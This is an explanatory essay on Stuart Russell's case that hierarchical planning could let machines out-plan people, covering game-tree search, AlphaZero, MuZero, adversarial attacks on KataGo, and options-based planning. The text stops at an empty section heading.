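# Hierarchical planning over long horizons, and whether machine search carries over from games to mathematics and real-world decisions

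## The claim that machines could out-plan people over long periods

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences in advance. Programs that plan have beaten world champions at chess and Go, and engineers use related methods for satellite navigation, transport scheduling and robot assembly. A hierarchical planner first chooses large units of behaviour, such as "fly to Los Angeles", and then fills in the smaller actions that carry them out. People run most of their lives this way. If machines learned to do the same, they might make better long-range decisions than people do.

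Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, has argued for years that machines could out-plan people over long periods. In a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he predicted that machines able to look further ahead than people, as they already could in Go, would make better real-world decisions once they also had more information. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks readers to plan for the possibility that machines will far exceed people at such decisions. Much of the book concerns the objectives that people give to machines. In his talks and interviews, he also explains how a machine could come to look so far ahead.

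### A trip to the airport

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts. In *Life* (2012), a keynote talk for planning researchers, Russell used the example of a traveller who can catch a flight from either San Francisco or Oakland. The *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as where she is, what time it is and whether the trains are running. An *action* is something she can do in that state, like walking to the station or ordering a taxi. Her *model* is whatever she uses to predict the result of an action, here a timetable, a map and some memory of Friday traffic. Prediction is easier for a chess program, because its model is the rules of chess.

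A traveler's *planning horizon* is how far ahead, in steps or time, she considers the effects of her actions. It is about a minute if she thinks only about getting out of the rain, and a week if she chooses an airport based on where her return flight lands. The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step. It makes long horizons hard to search, because b actions at each of d steps give b^d possible sequences. With five actions per step, there are 625 possible itineraries over four steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. *Tree search* means exploring such sequences as a branching tree before choosing one. A fast computer could still check all 95 trillion, but at fifty steps there are about 10^35, and no program can explore more than a tiny fraction of them.

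One way to reduce the work of planning is to stop early and estimate the rest. A *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. The traveller knows, without imagining the security queue, that standing on the platform three hours before departure is a good state. The true value of a state s is V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where each r is the reward at one step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The value depends on how the agent behaves from then on, so the formula assumes some rule of behaviour.

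That rule is a *policy*, meaning that it gives an action for each state. A plan in the everyday sense is a fixed list of actions, which is enough when nothing can go wrong. "Take the train, but get a taxi if none has come by 7.15" still gives her something to do if the train doesn't come. Russell's *If We Succeed* makes the same distinction. When the results of actions are certain, a problem-solving program searches for the lowest-cost sequence that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system (one that learns from rewards) deals with cases where chance affects the results, and searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

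A *primitive action* is the smallest action a planner can take, such as one move on a board or one command to a muscle. An *abstract action* is made up of many smaller actions. In the *Life* slides, "go to San Francisco airport" breaks down into walking to the station and riding the train. The walk would break down further into strides, and finally into muscle commands.

### The argument in steps

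Russell's case, as it emerges from the book, the talks and the interviews, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines beat the best people at games such as Go partly because they search further ahead. This is empirical: a researcher can switch the search off and measure how much worse the program plays.
2. Game programs search one small step at a time, and in ordinary life the same number of small steps covers almost no time, so the advantage stays inside the games. This is empirical as to how many small steps a drive or a career contains, and arithmetic from there on.
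3. Abstract actions remove the obstacle, because a handful of them can span months or years. This is partly mathematical, since the saving in computation follows once somebody supplies a good hierarchy. Whether real life contains large actions whose results a planner can predict is an empirical matter.
4. Machines could discover useful abstract actions for themselves. This is empirical too, and it is a forecast.
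5. Machines could therefore look further ahead than people in real decisions, and decide better.

The last two words of the conclusion add the assumption that distant consequences are predictable enough to be worth working out.

The evidence for the first premise is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the reigning champion Ke Jie in 2017. In *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from around 2018, Russell credited the program with two strengths. It could judge positions well enough to play at a professional level with its look-ahead cut to a single move, and it could follow lines of play 40, 50 or 60 moves deep. Considering every possibility at that depth would mean examining something like 10^200 of them, so the program explores only moves that look promising or whose value is still uncertain. Human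 players cannot look that far ahead, in Russell's view mainly because they lack the short-term memory to picture the board correctly after fifty moves.

In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 episode of the physics and philosophy podcast Mindscape, Russell said that if each move were a command to the muscles, looking fifty moves ahead would reach only about a tenth of a second into the future, which is useless for deciding anything. He made a similar comparison in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an undated interview about the book, where he said that AlphaGo can look 60 or more moves ahead, while driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions. Such figures rest on a rough calculation in the *Life* slides, which gives a person 640 muscles and each muscle ten commands a second.

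| What a person does | Muscle commands, on Russell's estimates | Where he gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Type one character | hundreds | Mindscape |
| Drive to work | tens of millions | getAbstract |
| Go to a conference | 3 billion | *Life* |
| Take a PhD | 1 trillion | Mindscape |
| Live for 100 years | 20 trillion | *Life* |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. At 6,400 commands a second, fifty commands would last less than a hundredth of a second rather than a tenth, but the argument holds even with an error of that size.

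Russell acknowledges that Go differs from life in more than the length of the step. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he mentioned two other ways in which chess is simpler: the rules are known, and the whole board is visible. Most of the real world is out of sight at any given moment, and he thought that coping with this would take "qualitatively different algorithms". On Mindscape he added that a stone placed on a Go board stays there, whereas a driver cannot know what other drivers will do. A driver also lacks an exact objective. A passenger who asks for the airport does not want to get there at all costs, and would not want the driver to go 200 miles around a fallen bridge and arrive an hour after the plane had left. Russell describes progress in AI as researchers removing such simplifying assumptions one at a time, with each removal multiplying the range of things machines can do by something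 like a thousand. In his view, AlphaGo and the chess program Deep Blue were no threat to humanity, but they were "a step towards it".

Russell told getAbstract that people manage despite the trillions by working at dozens of levels of abstraction at once, from tiny movements of the steering wheel, through driving to work and running a week-long project with colleagues, up to raising children. Someone writing a book is at any moment typing one character of one word in one sentence of one chapter. According to the *Life* slides, two properties reduce the computation this takes. The first is modularity, which means that once a speaker has decided to say the word "tongue", the movements that produce the "t" do not depend on anything else going on in her life. The second is scale, because a single high-level decision settles the general direction of billions of small ones and lets a planner look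 further ahead with exponentially less computation. The planner can then keep its plan detailed for the near future and vague for the far future. Russell thinks the vague part is still worth having because, as the slides put it, high-level, long-term decisions have a large and "reasonably predictable" effect on how well things go, and the third premise fails without this claim.

Programs with some capacity for hierarchical planning date from the mid-1970s. Russell told Mindscape that known algorithms can already construct very long plans if a person supplies the hierarchy, stating which actions are primitive and which larger actions they make up. His example was a factory's schedule for a month, which breaks down into some 600 million manufacturing operations. A search over individual operations would not come close to planning the whole first day.

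The difficulty is in supplying the high-level actions. On Mindscape, Russell called the invention of abstract actions by the machine itself one of the big missing pieces in AI. Eight years earlier, the *Life* slides had included the same question of where high-level actions come from. People mostly inherit theirs. Taking a PhD was not always a possible action, and emailing someone or looking them up on Google became possible only recently. Cultures developed these actions slowly and individuals learn them, so the intelligence, as he put it, is in some sense not in the individual at all. The fourth premise is therefore more demanding than it sounds, because it requires a machine to invent abstract actions, which a single person seldom does.

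In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that several breakthroughs had to happen before machines came anywhere near superhuman intelligence. Rohin Shah's summary of the book in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, lists the discovery of hierarchy among them, along with language understanding, cumulative learning and the management of a machine's own thinking. When getAbstract asked Russell which of these breakthroughs mattered most, he chose reasoning and planning over long time scales. In 2022, *If We Succeed* still listed "decision-making over long timescales" among the areas that need conceptual breakthroughs, and Russell thought it overly optimistic to suppose that more data or computing power would make these breakthroughs unnecessary.

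Russell was careful about dates because he thought breakthroughs were unpredictable. His favourite example is nuclear physics, where Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as moonshine in September 1933 and Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction the next day. When pressed on Mindscape in 2020, Russell put seriously risky, human-level AI towards the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. Shah disagreed with him about the need for breakthroughs. He could imagine powerful systems arising from learning alone, without any of the conceptual advances on Russell's list, and he took this to be the implicit belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. On that view, a machine might acquire abstract actions as a by-product of training, without any researcher solving the problem as Russell posed it.

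### Three meanings of transfer

The question of whether success at games transfers to mathematics or to business is at least three questions, depending on what has to transfer.

Russell does not claim that a trained game-playing system itself carries over to other tasks, which would require AlphaGo's network to steer a car or draft a contract with no further training. On Mindscape he stressed how narrow trained networks were at the time. A system that has learned to recognise animals from millions of photographs could not identify which of them might pick up a suitcase.

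The algorithm could carry over from games to other problems. Engineers would keep the search and learning procedures and train a new network on the new problem, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess as well as Go. The new problem must meet the algorithm's requirements. According to *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), a blog post on combining AlphaZero with abstract actions, the program has to simulate the game forwards and know exactly what the board will look like after each move. Expanding the tree of moves is trivial in chess and Go but extremely difficult in the real world.

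Perhaps only the general method carries over from games: predict what each available action would lead to, estimate how good the results are, and take the action with the best prospects. The model, value function, actions and search method could all differ. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell gave the example of driving. Engineers who wrote rules for self-driving cars kept meeting situations that no rule covered, such as a little girl cycling the wrong way round a traffic circle. A chess program constantly meets unfamiliar positions and deals with them by looking ahead. Russell expected look-ahead to improve driving as much as it had improved AlphaGo, although a car's planner would also have to guess what other drivers intend, which requires a very different design.

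Russell considers AlphaGo's design not very different from that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, or even from that of Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. He recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and other researchers used to think a Go program would have to divide the board into weakly connected regions, as human players do. A person's work, shopping and home life are also weakly connected, so they expected that solving Go would teach them something useful for the real world. Russell found AlphaGo "a little bit disappointing" because it won without dividing the board this way.

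His own argument depends only on the recipe carrying over, with one large change. The planner would search over abstract actions instead of game moves. If a planner built this way from scratch worked, it would support his argument. The argument isn't weakened by the fact that a Go network can only play Go.

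## How search defeats people at chess and Go

Programs have beaten the best chess and Go players with two different designs. Deep Blue and the later chess program Stockfish examine a vast number of positions and evaluate each one with little computation, while AlphaGo and its successors examine far fewer and evaluate each one with a large neural network. Both designs look ahead, so they seem to support Russell's first premise, that machines win partly by searching further than people can. How strongly they support it depends on how much of the programs' playing strength comes from search.

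### Minimax and pruning

A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, scores the positions it has reached and works backwards using a rule called *minimax*. When it is the program's turn, a position gets the score of the best position the program can move to. When it is the opponent's turn, a position gets the score of whichever next position is worst for the program, since the opponent will choose that one.

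Suppose the program has two moves. The opponent has two replies to the first, worth 3 and 5 to the program, so the move is worth 3. The program then turns to the second move and finds a reply worth 2. It can skip the remaining replies, because the second move is now worth at most 2 and the first is worth 3.

Skipping replies like this is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and it saves a great deal of work without ever changing the move that minimax would choose. Chess positions have roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), so a search four moves deep for each side ends in 30^8 positions, about 656 billion. If the program examines the best move first at every turn, pruning reduces that to about 2 × 30^4, or 1.6 million. The exponent halves, so the same computer can look about twice as far ahead. A program can't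 know the best move in advance, but it can run a shallow search first and use the results to order the moves for a deeper one.

The choice of move then depends on the scores at the bottom of the tree. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish produced them. The program added up weighted features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish first played out the captures in a small extra search. It also searched promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones, took its opening moves from a book and looked up perfect play once only six or sometimes seven pieces remained. Deep Blue had a very similar architecture. More recent versions of Stockfish score positions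 with a small, fast neural network but still use alpha-beta search.

This design never worked well in Go. The board has 361 points to play on, which kept the search shallow, and programmers could not write a scoring rule good enough to make up for that.

### The AlphaZero loop

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The probabilities serve as a first guess at a policy, and the estimate serves as a value function. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses both outputs to build a tree one position at a time. Adding a position takes one *simulation*,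 which has four stages.

The first stage is selection. The program starts at the current position and walks down the part of the tree it has already built. At each position s, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√(total visits)/(1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move. P(s,a) is the probability the network initially assigns to the move. N(s,a) counts how often simulations have taken the move, "total visits" is the sum of those counts for every move at s, and c sets how much the program explores. The first term is larger for moves that have led to better positions in earlier simulations. The second is larger for moves with a higher initial probability, and it shrinks as simulations take that move more often.

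Take a position with 100 visits and two moves, and let c = 1.

| Move | Q | P | N | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.074 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.4 × 10/21 = 0.190 | 0.640 |

Move A has the higher average value, and the network rated it higher at the start, but the program explores B next because it has visited B less often. If B's average stayed at 0.45, the program would visit B twelve times in a row before returning to A.

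The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The program adds that position (expansion) and runs the network on it once to get move probabilities and a value (evaluation). It then carries the value back up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average (backup). If the new position beyond B were valued at 0.24, B's average would fall from 0.45 to (20 × 0.45 + 0.24)/21 = 0.44. When the thinking time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the highest average, because a high average may come from a few lucky visits, while a move gets many visits only if it holds up when examined repeatedly.

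A neural network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax carries the largest of these errors up to the root of the search tree, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors can cancel. They suggest this may be why the method works well with a network that is powerful but occasionally wrong.

Self-play training makes the network better. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running a search before every move, and for each position it stored the search's visit proportions π and the eventual winner z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

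(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the moves the search preferred, which are usually much stronger than the network's own first guesses. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves still. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

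AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, with a separate network for each game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, published version, December 2018) reports a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish under tournament time controls. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These counts overstate the difference in computation, because running a large network once takes far more arithmetic than scoring a position with Stockfish, and AlphaZero had four specialised chips. But they do show that searching more positions doesn't guarantee a win. DeepMind later used the same loop in AlphaProof, a system that searches for formal mathematical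 proofs.

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of each game to work out where a move would lead. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned its own model instead. It learns three functions. The first turns the program's observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the policy and the value from a hidden state. The search works much like AlphaZero's, except that each step down the tree uses the second function's predictions instead of the rules. The only training targets are future rewards, values and policies, so the hidden state doesn't have to look like a chessboard. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on Atari video games.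 Engineers have since tried it on industrial problems.

### How much of the edge comes from looking ahead

AlphaGo Zero gives the clearest case for search. Silver and colleagues rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. When the same network played its most probable move without looking ahead, it reached 3,055. The network alone was already a very strong player, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. Search added the other 2,130 points, which took the program far beyond any human. If the Elo formula held over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

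Ruoss and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, 5 seconds a move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess, 400 simulations a move | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess, 400 simulations a move | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The Go and chess ratings come from different scales, so only the differences within each game can be compared, and even those need caution. Strong chess players often draw, which compresses chess ratings, and 400 simulations is a small search. The chess figures also use the value network, which has to score the position after each legal move to choose one, so they still include one move of look-ahead. With the policy network alone, AlphaZero fell to 1,777 and Leela to 2,292. Search clearly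 helps in both games, but networks depend on it much less in chess.

These comparisons leave out the role of search during training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the results of searches, so its 3,055 points are partly a product of search too. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured the effects of search during training and during play separately, using MuZero on eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a 9×9 board. They scored each version from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the full program. A version that never looked more than one step ahead reached a median of 46.7. Deeper search for computing the training targets raised this to 68.5, and deeper search for choosing actions during training raised it to 66.7. Doing both raised it to 90.3. Keeping the search on when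 the program was evaluated after training added only the last ten points or so.

Of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tested, only Go and Acrobot, in which the program has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, gained strongly from search at play time. Even in Go, they found that a network could learn to play reasonably well from searches only two steps deep. On most of the tasks, search helped mainly in training the network, and fairly shallow search was enough. This weakens the simple idea that machines win by following one line of play further than anyone else, although that idea still fits a full game of Go better than it fits Atari.

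*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much computation during play can be replaced by computation during training in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much they searched when they played. On the 9×9 board, a program given ten times more computation in training needed about fifteen times less in play to reach the same strength, down to the point where it did not search at all. Jones had expected added strength to take much less computation in play than in training. He suggested that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Hex has very simple rules and 9×9 is a small board, so the exact exchange rate may not hold elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling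 and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions that strength grows similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the exchange rate.

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program that doesn't search when it plays. They took 10 million human games, used Stockfish's search to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data. But the training data came from search, and producing it took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single processor.

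The network also remained weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and *Stop Regressing* (2024) likewise reports that a better training target closed the gap with AlphaZero on puzzles. In a tournament of whole games, though, Ruoss and colleagues rated their network at 2,299, AlphaZero at 2,470, and Stockfish at 2,711 when given the same time per move it had used to label the data. A whole game requires dozens of decisions in a row, rather than the one short sequence of moves in a puzzle, and one bad move can lose it.

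Networks without search have improved since. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that the Leela team built to play well rather than to copy Stockfish. It could recognise fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network reached grandmaster strength with its policy alone. The paper's own match is weak evidence for this, because the network won five games against a single player rated a little over 2,100, well below a grandmaster. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the Computer Chess Rating Lists had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela with search at 3,444 on 19 April 2026.

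Russell also expects look-ahead to help machines with situations they have never met, but the results from MuZero are discouraging. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a simplified Pac-Man and then moved them to unfamiliar mazes. Search helped only slightly with the learned model and more with a perfect simulator, but even then scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes. The value function and policy guide the search, so if they misjudge an unfamiliar situation, looking further ahead does little good.

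### How far ahead people look

People search less than machines, but psychologists have not settled how much of human skill comes from searching. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2025 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes recordings of brain activity which suggest that people imagine a sequence of states step by step at about 800 milliseconds a state. At that rate, a person would cover 75 states in a minute, while AlphaZero covers 3.6 million positions and Stockfish 3.6 billion. The human figure comes from much simpler tasks than chess. The brain also replays sequences faster than people can consciously follow, with gaps of 40 to 200 milliseconds between states, but even the fastest of these rates would give only 1,500 states a minute.

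The best evidence that better players look further ahead comes from 4-in-a-row, a simpler game than chess or Go. Van Opheusden and colleagues had people play it on a 4-by-9 board, where it is easy to learn but has about 10^16 possible positions. They fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by counting patterns such as three in a row, builds a small search tree from the most promising moves, discards weak branches and, like people, sometimes overlooks a pattern. The models fitted to experts searched more deeply and overlooked fewer patterns than those fitted to novices. Expertise therefore improved both search and judgement, and AlphaZero improves in the same two ways.

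Researchers still dispute whether chess experts owe their strength to deeper search or better pattern recognition. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move and found no difference between stronger and weaker ones. But stronger players could rebuild a position from memory after a glance. William Chase and Herbert Simon later found that players rebuilt legal positions better than scrambled ones, and concluded that they store familiar patterns, called chunks. Evidence for search comes from experimenters who made players choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, which should disrupt search but not recognition. Experts suffered more than novices. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention one compromise, in which deeper search turns a novice into an expert and better pattern recognition turns an expert into a grandmaster.

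Stronger players are also better at choosing when to think longer. An analysis of 12.5 million online games used Stockfish to estimate how much a player stood to gain by thinking longer in each position. Players spent more time on positions where the estimated gain was larger, and strong players did this more than weak ones.

People can learn some of AlphaZero's chess concepts without searching more than before. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network for concepts that did not appear in human games, and picked out positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was very small, and some of the gain could have come from practice with this kind of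 puzzle. Still, the grandmasters had not gained memory or speed, which suggests that part of AlphaZero's advantage was knowledge that was new to people. Russell's explanation, that people lose track of the board after many moves, would account for only the rest of the advantage.

### Games that superhuman programs lose

A program can be far stronger than any human and still have weaknesses that neither self-play nor search has found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that combines an AlphaZero-style network with tree search. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo evaluated as safe, then surrounded and captured the ring.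 Human experts learned the method and beat superhuman programs without computer help.

The selection rule above suggests why search did not prevent KataGo's losses. Search favors moves that the network rates as probable or that led to good values in earlier simulations. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, it gives little probability to the moves that would save the ring, and its evaluations further down the tree repeat the mistake. Letting KataGo search more positions made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The mistake survived training because self-play gave KataGo little incentive to build such rings, and so seldom produced the positions that would have corrected the network.

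In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, running repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learned from the other, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attack, but every defended program lost to new attackers trained against it.

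No person beats KataGo by ordinary play, so the first premise still holds despite these defeats. But the defeats show that a program with a long winning record can still misjudge a whole family of positions. KataGo did so even though it had the exact rules and had played millions of practice games, and a planner with a less accurate model would have more ways to go wrong.

### What games supply

The loop that produced AlphaZero depends on several features of board games. The most obvious is exact rules, which AlphaZero used to work out where each move led and to recognise when a game was over and who had won. MuZero showed that a program can learn a good enough substitute, but a planner gains less from looking further ahead with a learned model than with an exact one. In the unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, more search with the learned model helped up to about 125 simulations per move, and beyond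 that performance dropped sharply as small prediction errors built up. With a perfect simulator, performance did not decline until 3,125 simulations.

A program can also restart a game immediately, and a loss has no lasting consequences. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or more than 1,300 games a second, on 5,000 specialised chips. Most of what its network learned came from these games, so being able to restart mattered for training the network as well as for search.

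Each game ended in a clear result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A quick win scored the same as a slow one. Games finished within a few hundred moves, and DeepMind counted chess games that ran too long as draws. Both players could see the whole board, and one player's gain was always the other's loss. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games of this kind.

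Finally, a player has few legal moves each turn, and the rules determine all of them. A chess player has about 30 to choose from and a Go player at most 362, including passing. The network can therefore give every move a probability and the search can start from the complete set, whereas a person planning a career has no complete list of options.

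## How abstract actions shorten a long plan

Alpha-beta pruning at best halves the exponent in b^d, and a good network reduces the number of moves worth considering. Neither helps enough for a drive to work, where Russell estimates that d is in the tens of millions. Hierarchical planning reduces the exponent by splitting one long search into many short ones.

### The arithmetic of subgoals

Suppose a planner has ten actions at each step and the goal is twelve steps away. A flat search, which uses only primitive actions, faces 10^12 possible sequences. Now suppose we know that a good plan passes through one particular state after four steps and another after eight. The planner can treat those two states and the goal as subgoals and search each four-step stretch separately. Each stretch has 10,000 sequences, so the three together have 30,000, about 33 million times fewer than the flat search.

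If each step allows b actions, dividing a plan of d steps into stretches of k steps reduces the number of sequences to search from b^d to (d/k) × b^k. The length of the whole plan is no longer in the exponent. With ten actions per step, a flat planner that can search a million sequences can look six steps ahead. With a subgoal every four steps, the same number of sequences covers a hundred stretches, or 400 steps.

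This assumes that the right subgoals are already given. A planner that has to choose them must also search among abstract plans. If each plan consists of three steps, with ten abstract actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,000 abstract plans. If the planner can identify one that works without filling in the details, it examines those 1,000 plans and then the 30,000 sequences for the one it chose. Otherwise, it may have to fill in all 1,000.

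| Search | Sequences examined |
|---|---|
| Flat, 12 steps | 10^12 |
| Three known subgoals | 30,000 |
| 1,000 abstract plans, one filled in | 31,000 |
| 1,000 abstract plans, all filled in | 30 million |

Even the search in the last row takes less than 1/30,000 as much work as flat search. But it takes about a thousand times as much work as the search in the row above, so a planner saves a great deal of work if it can judge an abstract plan early.

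For longer plans, the planner can add more levels. Suppose each action at one level becomes four actions at the level below. One search produces a top-level plan of four abstract steps. The planner then runs four searches at the next level and sixteen at the level below that, which gives a plan of 64 primitive actions. If each of these 21 searches covers 10^4 sequences, the total is 210,000, compared with 10^64 for a flat search. A plan four times as long, with 256 actions, needs one more level and 85 searches, or 850,000 sequences, which is about four times the work.

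Craig Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) proves that hierarchical planning can reduce the size of the search space from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, under certain assumptions about the hierarchy. Most of the later theory is about what happens when those assumptions fail.

### Options

So far an abstract action has been just a jump from one subgoal to the next. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a precise definition that also covers chance and reward. They called their version an *option*, and it has three parts:

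- an initiation set, which lists the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Their example is opening a door. The agent may start the option in any state where a door is present. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open. A robot's option for docking with its battery charger might start only when the charger is in sight, so an engineer has to write a policy only for those states. An option can also have a time limit, so that the robot gives up on a charger it can't reach.

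Because an option contains a policy, the hand can keep turning the knob if it sticks a little. Sutton and colleagues also treat each primitive action as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can compare "turn left" and "drive to work" in the same search.

To make that comparison, the planner needs to know what an option is worth. If an option lasts k steps and ends in state s_k, the value of a state s under the best choice of options is

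V(s) = max over options of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s_k)].

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier value formula. The last term is the best value available from the state where the option ends, discounted by γ^k because the agent reaches that state k steps later. Both k and that state may depend on chance. When k is always 1, this is the ordinary equation for primitive actions.

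Suppose a traveller has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and values being at the airport at 20. The train takes three steps with a reward of −1 per step, so its value is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87. A taxi takes one step with a reward of −8, so its value is −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10, and she should take the train. If the train is late half the time and then takes five steps, its value is 7.71 on those days and 9.79 on average, which makes the taxi slightly better. The planner can compare the options in both cases without simulating the journey itself. It needs only each option's expected discounted reward, where the option might end and how long it might take.

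Long jumps also speed up the calculation of values. One standard method sweeps repeatedly over all the states, and each sweep passes information about a reward back from a state to the states just before it. Ho, Abel and colleagues point out in *The value of abstraction* (2019) that each sweep carries this information further when the model includes abstract actions. Information about a reward twelve steps away takes twelve sweeps to arrive if the model has only primitive actions, but three with suitable four-step options.

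However, adding options to a search makes it smaller only if the planner skips some of the plans made of primitive actions. A planner with ten primitive actions and ten four-step options has twenty choices at each decision. Three decisions give 8,000 sequences, some of which reach twelve steps ahead. If the planner also checks every twelve-step plan made of primitive actions, it has more work than it did without options.

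A planner also needs to ignore detail in its states. The action "cross the river" can end at thousands of slightly different spots on the far bank, and a planner that treated each as a separate outcome would again have too many branches to search. Ho and colleagues describe a hiker who thinks only about whether she is west or east of the river, which is all she needs to know to decide that she must cross it to get back to camp.

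Small errors built up when MuZero searched further ahead with its learned model. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) expect abstract actions to reduce this problem, because the planner applies its model fewer times to cover the same distance. Suppose a one-step model predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time. It has about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps right. If five abstract actions cover the same distance and the model predicts the end of each correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 77% chance of getting all five right.

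The 95% is an assumption, and it's better than the one-step model's 82% over 200 steps. An option can reach such a figure because its policy corrects errors on the way. The traveller gets to the station whichever pavement she takes and however many red lights she meets, although nobody could predict her individual strides. Russell's claim that high-level decisions have reasonably predictable effects is plausible for actions like this one, but less obvious for "start a company", where the agent has much less power to correct what goes wrong.

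### Hierarchical task networks

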